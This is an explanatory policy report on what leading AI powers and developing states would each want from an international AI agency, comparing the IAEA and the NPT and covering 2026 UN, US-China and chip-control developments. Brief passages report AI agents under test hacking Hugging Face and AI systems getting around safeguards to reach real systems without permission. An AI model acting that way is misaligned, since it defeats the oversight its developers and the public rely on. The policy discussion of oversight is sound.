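# What leading AI powers and developing nations would each want from an international AI agency, and what the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows about unequal obligations

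## The two groups of states, the proposed agency and its nuclear model

An international AI agency is a proposed intergovernmental body for advanced artificial intelligence. Its advocates want it to set rules, check whether states and companies follow them, share the technology's benefits, or do some combination of these. No such agency exists as of December 2026. Many proposals are modelled on the international control of nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects reactors and fuel plants, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five members keep nuclear weapons and bars the others from acquiring them.

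Two groups of states would have to agree on an AI agency. Leading AI states are those whose companies or institutes build the most capable models, known as frontier models. In 2026 these states are the United States and China. Developing states are the low- and middle-income countries. Most of them belong to the Group of 77, and at the UN's talks on AI they negotiated as a bloc of 134, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Outsiders commonly expect leading states to want an agency that stops dangerous capabilities from spreading and races from starting, and developing states to want technology, money and a vote. These are guesses, and governments do not always act on the interests that outsiders assign to them. Some states also don't fit neatly into either group. China builds frontier models yet usually sides with the Group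 of 77 at the UN, and most rich states buy frontier models rather than build them.

### How unevenly states hold AI

"Access" to AI can mean using a model, adapting it, running it on one's own machines or building a new one. The gap between states is much wider in building models than in using them.

Building advanced AI depends on compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States at about 75% of the world's AI compute, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%. All other countries, including Japan, India and the whole of Africa, share the remaining 5% or so. These figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that catalogues AI hardware, and cover large chip clusters as of May 2025.

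The percentages also describe a sample. The American share corresponds to about 1.1 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, whereas Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million. Compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, which is not fast enough to explain the difference. The percentages therefore give a rough picture, though other measures agree with it. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The writer Dror Poleg, using Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models, as of August 2026.

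Governments own little of this hardware. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and it is based in Taiwan, which has no seat at the UN. An agency whose members are states would have to reach these firms through the governments that host them.

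Rich states outside the two leaders cannot easily catch up alone. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the cluster it runs on from $3 billion to more than $20 billion. They call these states "bridge powers" and argue that each must either rely on American or Chinese systems, which the supplier may degrade or cut off, or hold back and fall behind. They are arguing for a joint project among such states, so they have a reason to overstate the drawbacks of the alternatives. Still, developing states face the same dilemma with far less money, which gives some rich states a grievance in common with poor ones.

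Use of AI is less lopsided. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026), traces both figures to Microsoft, which publishes them as a series. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put the shares at 24.7% and 14.1% for the second half of 2025. The gap has grown from 10.6 to 12.6 percentage points, and Microsoft describes the divide as widening. However, the ratio of the North's share to the South's has barely changed, rising from about 1.75 to about 1.78.

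Widespread use of AI does not make a state an AI power. In early 2026 the United Arab Emirates had the highest share of working-age adults using generative AI, at 70.1%, while the United States came 21st with 31.3%, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*. These estimates are uncertain because Microsoft infers them from traffic on its own platforms and scales the result up to whole populations. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) also warns that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. About two billion people, 24% of humanity, have no internet connection.

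States also differ in how much say they have. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by an advisory body that the UN Secretary-General convened, examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, were party to none. The count left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, so it measures exclusion from the smaller groups where rich states tend to write the rules. IPS News reported that a UN scientific panel repeated the number in July 2026 and added that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

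### What an agency could do

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, collected 49 proposals for new international AI bodies and sorted them into seven models. Bodies built on some of these models would only build scientific agreement, host political talks or run joint research. Four functions would give an agency power over states and companies or make it worth joining.

An agency could set standards, for example on the tests a developer must run before releasing a model. In a design by Trager and others, the agency would certify whole countries. Each state would regulate its own companies, the agency would check that the national rules met the international standard, and members would put up trade barriers against countries without a certificate. The design is appealing partly because no foreign inspector would need to see company secrets.

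The agency could carry out inspections. Ho and others suggest a scale of measures, from self-reporting up to finding and visiting large data centres. Another proposal would add verification through mechanisms built into the chips.

The agency could respond to incidents by collecting reports of AI systems that have gone wrong and warning other governments early. It could also share benefits in the form of models, computing time, training or money. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) found that existing arms-control bodies use benefits to attract members. The IAEA helps states with nuclear energy, and the organisation that polices the chemical weapons ban supports peaceful chemistry.

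These functions appeal to different governments. A government that worries about other countries' frontier models will care most about inspection. A government with no frontier developer in its country gives up little by accepting inspection but sees little benefit from it, so it will care most about what the agency distributes. Maas and Villalobos leave open whether one body should have both functions, as the IAEA does, and whether it should decide by consensus or by majority.

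They also caution that plans modelled on decades-old organisations may underestimate how much world politics has changed, and that states now tend to extend existing bodies and rules to new problems instead of creating new organisations.

### The IAEA and the NPT

The IAEA is an agency and the NPT is a treaty, but people who call for "an IAEA for AI" often conflate the two. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before the NPT, to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and limit military ones. In its early years it mainly inspected plants and materials covered by particular supply agreements. The NPT then gave the agency its main inspection task, which is checking that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them.

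The IAEA can only inspect and report. Its inspectors report to a Board of Governors, which can refer a state to the UN Security Council, and only the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force. Wasil and colleagues give Iran as an example. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA then inspected, found Iran in breach of the NPT and reported it to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Iran and six powers negotiated a deal in 2015, but the United States left it in 2018 while the IAEA was still confirming that Iran complied.

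The NPT has no staff of its own. It is a bargain in three parts:

- On weapons, the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise not to pass any on, and every other member promises never to acquire one and accepts IAEA inspection.
- On peaceful technology, all members keep the right to nuclear energy, and those able to help others with it undertake to do so.
- On disarmament, all members, the five included, undertake to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and giving up nuclear weapons.

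The two classes of member come from the NPT, and states could in principle have an inspecting agency without them. India, Pakistan and Israel already belong to the IAEA without having joined the NPT. The IAEA has a milder inequality on its Board, where 13 of the 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology and the full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms.

### From "an IAEA for AI" to the Bridgetown summit

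Academics had already suggested agencies modelled on the IAEA when the idea entered political debate in 2023. That year, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and two colleagues proposed an international authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, asked for a treaty as well as an agency. They wanted the UN's International Law Commission to draft the treaty, with the NPT and the IAEA as models.

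*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons are a narrow kind of military technology while AI is used throughout the economy, that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the work on it, and that experts disagree about the danger. Hatz accepts most of these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful, because it can show which nuclear measures would fail for AI.

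One of the failures she recounts is the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the UN in 1946. It would have given an international body control of the world's fissionable raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, and Boudreaux and others, whom Hatz cites, conclude that it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the NPT became possible only later, once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting the bomb. By that reasoning, an agreement on AI has to wait until the leading states see a similar benefit in restraint.

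The UN has taken a less intrusive approach to AI than inspections. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by its advisory body, proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a capacity-building network and a global fund. In 2024, all 193 member states adopted a Global Digital Compact that commits them to cooperate more on AI. In August 2025, the General Assembly created two AI bodies.

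The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (Danish, 2026, *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*). The panel's job is to assess evidence, and its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The report also notes that companies still run many of the safety assessments of their own systems, according to The Next Web (2026). The panel has no power to run these assessments itself.

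The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments discuss the subject with companies, researchers and campaigners. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that it opened in Geneva in July 2026 with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. Many of the 118 countries outside the clubs therefore now have at least a place to speak. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can bind a state or inspect anything. Outside the UN, China has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization.

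Pressure for something stronger grew in the autumn. At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns over AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, urged developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him but gave no details. The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Delegates took up this and other appeals in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026).

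At the end of that summit, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants wanted frontier models kept under human control. They also wanted shared regional pools of chips, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power.

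Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The only scheduled chance to strengthen the panel and the Dialogue is a review in 2027 or 2028, though member states can propose a resolution sooner. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for the developing countries' bloc, told Stokel-Walker that any UN role beyond hosting discussions would depend on winning over the US government and its allies, which he called "an extremely uphill task".

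## What the leading AI states and their allies want

Oweke thought the US government would be the hardest to win over to an international AI agency, although the United States would be expected to be its chief sponsor if leading states wanted the agency for stability. Part of the explanation is that "stability" covers four different aims. A government can pursue one while working against another, and it can pursue some without any agency.

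### Four aims

Leading states want to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) describes two disclosures by Anthropic that explain this worry. In November 2025, the company reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to carry out 80 to 90% of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, and had broken into roughly four of them. In April 2026, it reported that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave that model to selected defenders first, but a competitor with a similar model might not do the same.

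They may also want to prevent a race. Two rival governments might both prefer to go slowly and test thoroughly. But if each fears that it will fall behind by slowing down alone, both will speed up and have less time to find out whether their newest models are safe. An agency could help if it let each government verify that the other had slowed down.

These states also want to learn of accidents quickly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). An agent that escapes from a laboratory in one country can attack computers in any other, so foreign governments have good reason to want an early warning.

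Finally, a leading state wants to preserve its lead and the secrets behind it, such as trained models, training methods and chip designs. Officials often present this pursuit of advantage as a safety measure. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, argues that American companies must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

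These aims conflict when anyone tries to design an agency around them. To confirm that a company is keeping to a limit on training, an inspector needs some access to its chips, training runs and test results. The more access inspectors have, the more a spy among them could learn. A leak would end the leading state's lead and spread the capability the agency was meant to contain, since anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. The certification scheme of Trager and others would keep foreign inspectors out, but the United States and China would then have to trust each other's regulators.

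Accident reports raise a milder version of the same problem. A government that admits a model has escaped also tells its rivals what the model can do and where its containment failed, so it will be tempted to report late and vaguely.

Leading states' wish to avoid a race conflicts most directly with their wish to stay ahead. The leader would lose its advantage in a pause that let the follower catch up, and the follower has little reason to accept a pause that keeps it behind. Cutting off a rival's supply of chips doesn't resolve this conflict, because the rival will conclude that it is in a race and start making its own chips.

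### The American position

Since early 2025, the US government's priority has been to keep its lead in AI. In February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told the AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to gain "centralized control" of AI. When the General Assembly approved the members of the UN's scientific panel in February 2026, the United States cast one of the two votes against, although the panel can only assess evidence.

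President Trump went further in September 2026, telling the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He also compared people who warn about AI to people who warn about climate change, as Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he called concerns about AI risk a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy".

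Trump accepts that AI needs some monitoring, but wants American authorities to do it. He said the Justice Department would watch AI closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). In a speech at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, he vowed to block "globalist regulation" and then described AI as "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026).

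This is strong evidence against the idea that leading states will naturally want an agency. But the United States may still have an interest in stability, since it was negotiating with China during the same months.

### Talks between the United States and China

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments had held their first AI dialogue by 24 September 2026. After a three-day summit in Washington that week, both announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for handling AI incidents. As quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), their statements are nearly identical, except that the White House refers to "SI" and the Chinese State Council to "AI".

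On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump had agreed to the alert system in September, but said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down.

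A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and to allow no major military operation without a human taking part. In the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Xi called on both countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but the account mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent is therefore the only source for the military commitments. The two leaders are due to meet again at the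 G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Chinese President Xi Jinping has called for shared rules and technical standards, and his government backs a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it offers especially to developing states. But China has not joined the governments calling for control of frontier models, and Chinese companies publish open-weight models that anyone with enough compute can run and adapt. A state trying to stop the spread of advanced AI would discourage such releases. China is behind in frontier models, so it gains from wide distribution and has less of an advantage to protect.

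On this evidence, both leading states want to hear about each other's accidents and avoid an unintended war. They can do that with a telephone line and regular meetings, without including any other country. Supporters of an agency can still take some encouragement from the nuclear precedent. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, five years before the NPT, so a private arrangement between rivals can come before a treaty.

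### The call from Finland and Norway

Demand for an agency came mostly from governments that do not lead in AI. On 21 September 2026, Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It cites recent cases in which AI systems got around their safeguards during testing and gained access to real systems without permission.

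The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They are most cautious about institutions, asking UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of training compute or tested ability above which stricter rules apply. The signatories don't specify the thresholds or what states would have to do once they had met.

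They say oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and that countries in every region should have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". Such access would help a poor country judge whether a model is safe, but it would not give the country chips or a model of its own.

The 22 names on the published list represent 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Most of the countries are rich, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but the presidents of Kenya and South Africa also signed. The United States and China did not sign, nor did the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

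Some of the absentees have their own plans. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to broker a global AI agreement when Britain takes over the G20 presidency, according to Stanciuc. President Emmanuel Macron of France wants countries to pool money and compute to build an advanced open-source model, so that none has to be a "vassal" of the great powers, as 정 (2026) reports in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*. Macron's plan might reduce Europe's dependence on American and Chinese suppliers, but it would add another frontier developer, do nothing to slow a race, and make advanced capabilities easier to get.

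Canada has pressed most persistently for a new body. At the APEC summit, Prime Minister Mark Carney called for coordinated oversight and, according to Agence France-Presse, proposed ways of monitoring AI and sharing lessons from incidents. He had met Xi the day before, and Canada's official account of the meeting records an agreement to strengthen cooperation but no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). On 3 December his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said governments needed to set up a global "technology stability board" very quickly because AI safety and cybersecurity were urgent (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

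The name of Carney's proposed board resembles that of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created the FSB in 2009, after the financial crisis, to bring together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. It has no founding treaty, and its standards do not legally bind its members. If Carney has the same model in mind, governments could start his board quickly and without ratification, but it would have none of the IAEA's inspection rights.

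A smaller step had come earlier, on 9 November, when governments (including Finland's), researchers and some of the largest AI companies issued a declaration in Paris. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), citing Agence France-Presse, reports that they promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Leading companies give up less in these two areas than in any other.

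Middle powers have an interest in an agency because they are exposed to accidents in models they do not build. They would give up little by accepting inspection, since they have no frontier lead to lose. For the same reason, an agency made up only of middle powers would have few frontier developers to inspect.

### The companies that would slow down

The heads of the main American AI companies have sounded more like the middle powers than like the US president. Amodei made an appeal to "pace the frontier", which Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed. He then went to the UN Security Council on 23 September with Altman and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. The three asked governments to work together and wanted shared testing standards and fuller incident reports, according to Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter controls.

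Hassabis had already made a more concrete proposal in July. He wants a standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). It would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The United States would lead the body, so foreign governments would depend on American judgements about American companies.

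Executives have good reason to ask governments for this, because a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to those that don't. They also stand to gain commercially, because rules that slow everyone protect whichever company is ahead, and compliance costs fall hardest on new entrants. Oweke complained to Stokel-Walker that the companies call on governments to band together but have "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses AI. The executives' support weakens the argument that safeguards must hurt American industry, but it has not changed the president's position.

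### Controlling chips instead of signing a treaty

The United States already has a way to limit the spread of frontier AI and protect its lead without an agency. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips. American companies design most of these chips, and making them requires equipment from a handful of suppliers, mainly in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Washington can restrict who builds advanced AI by restricting who buys the chips, without getting other states' consent or letting foreign inspectors into American data centres. Nuclear exporters restrict sales in a similar way alongside the NPT.

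In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department tried to turn these controls into a worldwide system. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule, put countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close partners, including the United Kingdom, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could obtain chips almost freely.
- Most other countries fell into a middle tier with a limit of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. Small orders did not count towards it, and approved data-centre operators could go beyond it. A government could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security.
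- China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes could get none.

The rule also restricted exports of the most powerful closed models, so that a country could not get around the chip limits by obtaining an already trained model.

It sorted countries into tiers of access, and one state decided each country's tier. The middle tier included India, Brazil and most of Africa, but also Poland, Switzerland and Israel. Of the 20 countries whose leaders signed the Finnish and Norwegian call in 2026, 11 had been in the middle tier, among them Estonia, Singapore and Kenya. An agency would have an obvious attraction for such states because they would help to write the rules.

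The tiers never took effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. It argued that the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as Dodge and Hochberg note, and that it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". The administration wanted those countries to buy American chips, and it chose leading the market over limiting the spread of capabilities when the two goals conflicted.

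The United States kept its chip controls on China, with exceptions. China can still buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one step below the company's best, if the seller has a licence. Chinese companies had also been renting time on restricted chips in data centres outside China, so they did not have to import them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department closed this gap with a rule that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent saw no contradiction in cooperating with China on accidents while restricting its access to compute.

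Chip controls are a limited substitute for an agreement. Smugglers and middlemen get around them. In 2025, Singapore charged three men with misstating the destination of servers. The controls cannot undo the release of an open-weight model. They also give the target country a reason to end its reliance on American chips. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own supply, though he thinks it is "probably many years behind". Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's advantage in these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. Because chip controls place no duty on American developers, they cannot reassure anyone worried about an accident in an American laboratory.

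### Whether a treaty would bind the United States more than China

Dodge and Hochberg make a blunt American case against a treaty. They argue that China wants AI arms control partly because it is behind and would benefit if everyone slowed down. They also argue that China expects to cheat, because American courts would enforce a treaty on American companies while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. They argue that inspections would not prevent cheating, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing message "with no inspectable change in inventory". They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny its adversaries chips, software and talent.

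The worry about cheating is reasonable, but it is an argument against treaties that rely on trust, and some arms-control treaties have relied on inspection instead. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, with inspectors from each side on the other's territory. The treaty delivered what the two sides had agreed for many years, though the United States left it in 2019, saying Russia had broken it. American law is also a weaker restraint than Dodge and Hochberg suppose, as the American exit from the Iran nuclear deal showed.

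Dodge and Hochberg's point about inspection is right for the uses of a model, since nobody can tell from outside what a chatbot is writing. It is much weaker for training, because a frontier training run needs a very large cluster of chips, which draws a great deal of power and comes from few suppliers. Their own policy of denying chips to China will fail unless officials can trace where chips go, and inspectors could use much of the same information to check a treaty. Some proposals would build the checks into the chips.

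Whether a slowdown would help the follower depends on what the treaty limits. A ceiling just above today's best models would stop the leader first and let China draw level. A rule that froze each country's compute at its present level would preserve an American advantage of about five to one, and Beijing would object, as the Soviet Union did to the Baruch Plan in 1946 on the same grounds. Dodge and Hochberg's claim that any slowdown helps the follower therefore describes a danger in some treaties, which American negotiators would have every reason to refuse, but their argument doesn't establish that every treaty would have this effect. They also call it "incredibly important" to find some way of controlling the spread of the most advanced capabilities.

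## What developing states want

Controlling the spread of advanced AI requires deciding which countries may have it. At the UN in September 2026, developing states objected to leaving that decision to the countries and companies already in the lead. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements by eleven governments outside the Western AI powers and China. Most of the developing states among them asked for more access to AI or a part in writing its rules. In the passages quoted, none of the eleven governments asked for an agency with inspectors.

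### Five demands

Developing states want to use the models that others build, at a price they can pay. Tarique Rahman, the prime minister of Bangladesh, said he did not want "today's digital divide to become tomorrow's artificial intelligence divide". He asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access to modern technologies. Technology transfer, a phrase from decades of trade and climate talks, means that the supplier hands over know-how along with the product. A cheap subscription to an American chatbot would give Bangladesh affordable access without that know-how.

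Estimates of how much poor countries would gain from AI vary widely. Dunya News cites the World Bank as saying that AI could let developing countries achieve a century of development in a decade if they close their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund thinks AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next decade, or roughly 0.4% a year. A government that believes the World Bank will resent any delay in getting the technology, but the IMF's figure would hardly justify a diplomatic dispute.

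A model also has to work in the languages people speak and on the problems they have. Existing models train on only a fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for open-source systems, unbiased data sets and "technology rooted in local ecosystems", in a speech quoted in Uribe Terán's *The AI Race* (2025). Morocco went to the French developer Mistral AI for help, and in September 2026 the company and Morocco's digital ministry announced two tools that recognise Arabic dialects, including Moroccan Darija, as Boechat reports. A government that can't find a willing developer needs an open-weight model and its own engineers.

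Running or adapting models on a large scale takes chips and money. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, backed a proposed UN fund for capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries develop their own skills and infrastructure. She also linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including the cobalt her country mines. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, made a similar connection and called for more mineral processing and technological development in Africa. Both imply that countries which supply the industry's raw materials should get more from it than mining jobs.

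Campaigners in developing countries ask for more than most of their governments do. The *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), from the Forum and the Global South Alliance, calls for "global public compute" and for common but differentiated responsibilities. That principle comes from climate treaties, where rich countries accept heavier duties because they did more to cause the problem. The NPT also gives its members unequal duties, but it places the stricter ones on states without nuclear weapons.

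India mainly wants each nation to be free to develop its own AI models and decide how to use them, which would cost other countries no money. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended this as "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem." Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, raised a similar concern about proposals to slow down frontier AI, telling the Security Council, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." He warned that if a few set the pace while restrictions held everyone else back, safety could turn into a strategy of technological exclusion, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026).

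The right to build is the hardest of these demands to reconcile with what leading states want. A leading state that sells a country a model or pays for its data centre can keep some control over how it is used, but has no such control over a country that trains its own models. An unlimited right to build would also cover the systems that an agency is supposed to contain.

Finally, developing states want a say in the rules. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the Congolese foreign minister, told the Security Council that developing countries cannot be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", and objected to their receiving standards they had little part in writing. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants AI to be governed by "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Barbados is rich by the World Bank's measure, but it negotiates with the Group of 77. Lamola said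 Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI.

Most of these speakers did not make clear whether an opportunity to shape rules would include a vote on them. Dar came closest to asking for equal standing, with forums open to every country under UN auspices. A seat would still be of limited use to some governments. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, points out that some delegations lack the expertise to follow a technical negotiation and some governments have no budget to send anyone. He works at the UN's university and so has an interest in the UN's role, but these states would face the same problem in any agency.

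### Disagreements about risk

These governments are united more by a fear of being excluded than by any shared view of the danger. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, reading a statement for President Bola Tinubu, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He accepted that AI could be used to wage war but wanted equal attention to what it could do for healthcare, education and farming.

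Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, had made a related point at a conference in Shanghai in July. "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning," he said (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). He thinks countries have to be able to take part in the AI economy before they regulate it. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, reached a similar position because he distrusts government in general. He promised not to regulate pre-emptively and offered limited liability to companies operating with AI agents. On this question Milei is much closer to Trump than to Mottley, although Argentina and Barbados both belong to the Group of 77.

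Pakistan takes the case for slowing AI down seriously. Dar said humans must keep the power to limit which capabilities AI develops and how fast. He wanted restraint and confidence-building measures for military AI, because faster decisions leave less time to correct a miscalculation. Pakistan has its own reasons to fear an accident, since both it and a neighboring rival have nuclear weapons. Dar's complaint was about who would control any slowdown, and he said decisions about the risks "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

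Other governments also combine the two concerns. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models, and Barbados hosted the safety summit in Bridgetown. Some developing states would therefore want a safety agency even if it did not give them technology, provided that they helped to run it. Nigeria would be harder to persuade, and an agency that began with restrictions would confirm its suspicions.

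### India and the least developed countries

Developing states include India, which trains its own models, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which the UN lists among the least developed countries. Both object to being left behind, but they face different obstacles.

India already has much of what a poorer country would ask an agency for. Its government subsidises computing power for Indian users and collects language data from the public, as the Indian official Abhishek Singh explained at a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #64 Local AI Policy Pathways for Sustainable Digital Economies*. India also has a large home market and many software engineers. It can therefore make progress without foreign aid, as long as other states do not restrict its supply of chips or limit the AI models it may train.

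The abandoned American diffusion rule's limit on chips for middle-tier countries would have mattered to India, which is trying to build competitive models, but would have made little practical difference to a country without the electricity and data centres to run even a fraction of the chips allowed.

A capability threshold would work much the same way. It would not stop the Congolese government from doing anything it could otherwise do in the next few years, but it might stop India's developers just as they reached it. India stayed out of the NPT because it objected to the treaty's two classes of members, and it would probably object to an AI treaty that let today's leaders train models India was forbidden to train.

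A least developed country can make little use of the right to build without money, power supplies and trained people. On a narrow view of its interests, it should accept limits on building in return for computing power and training, but Wagner's speech suggests that the Congolese government takes a broader view. A country that gives up the right to build because it can't afford to build today may regret this when costs fall, particularly if the treaty has no expiry date.

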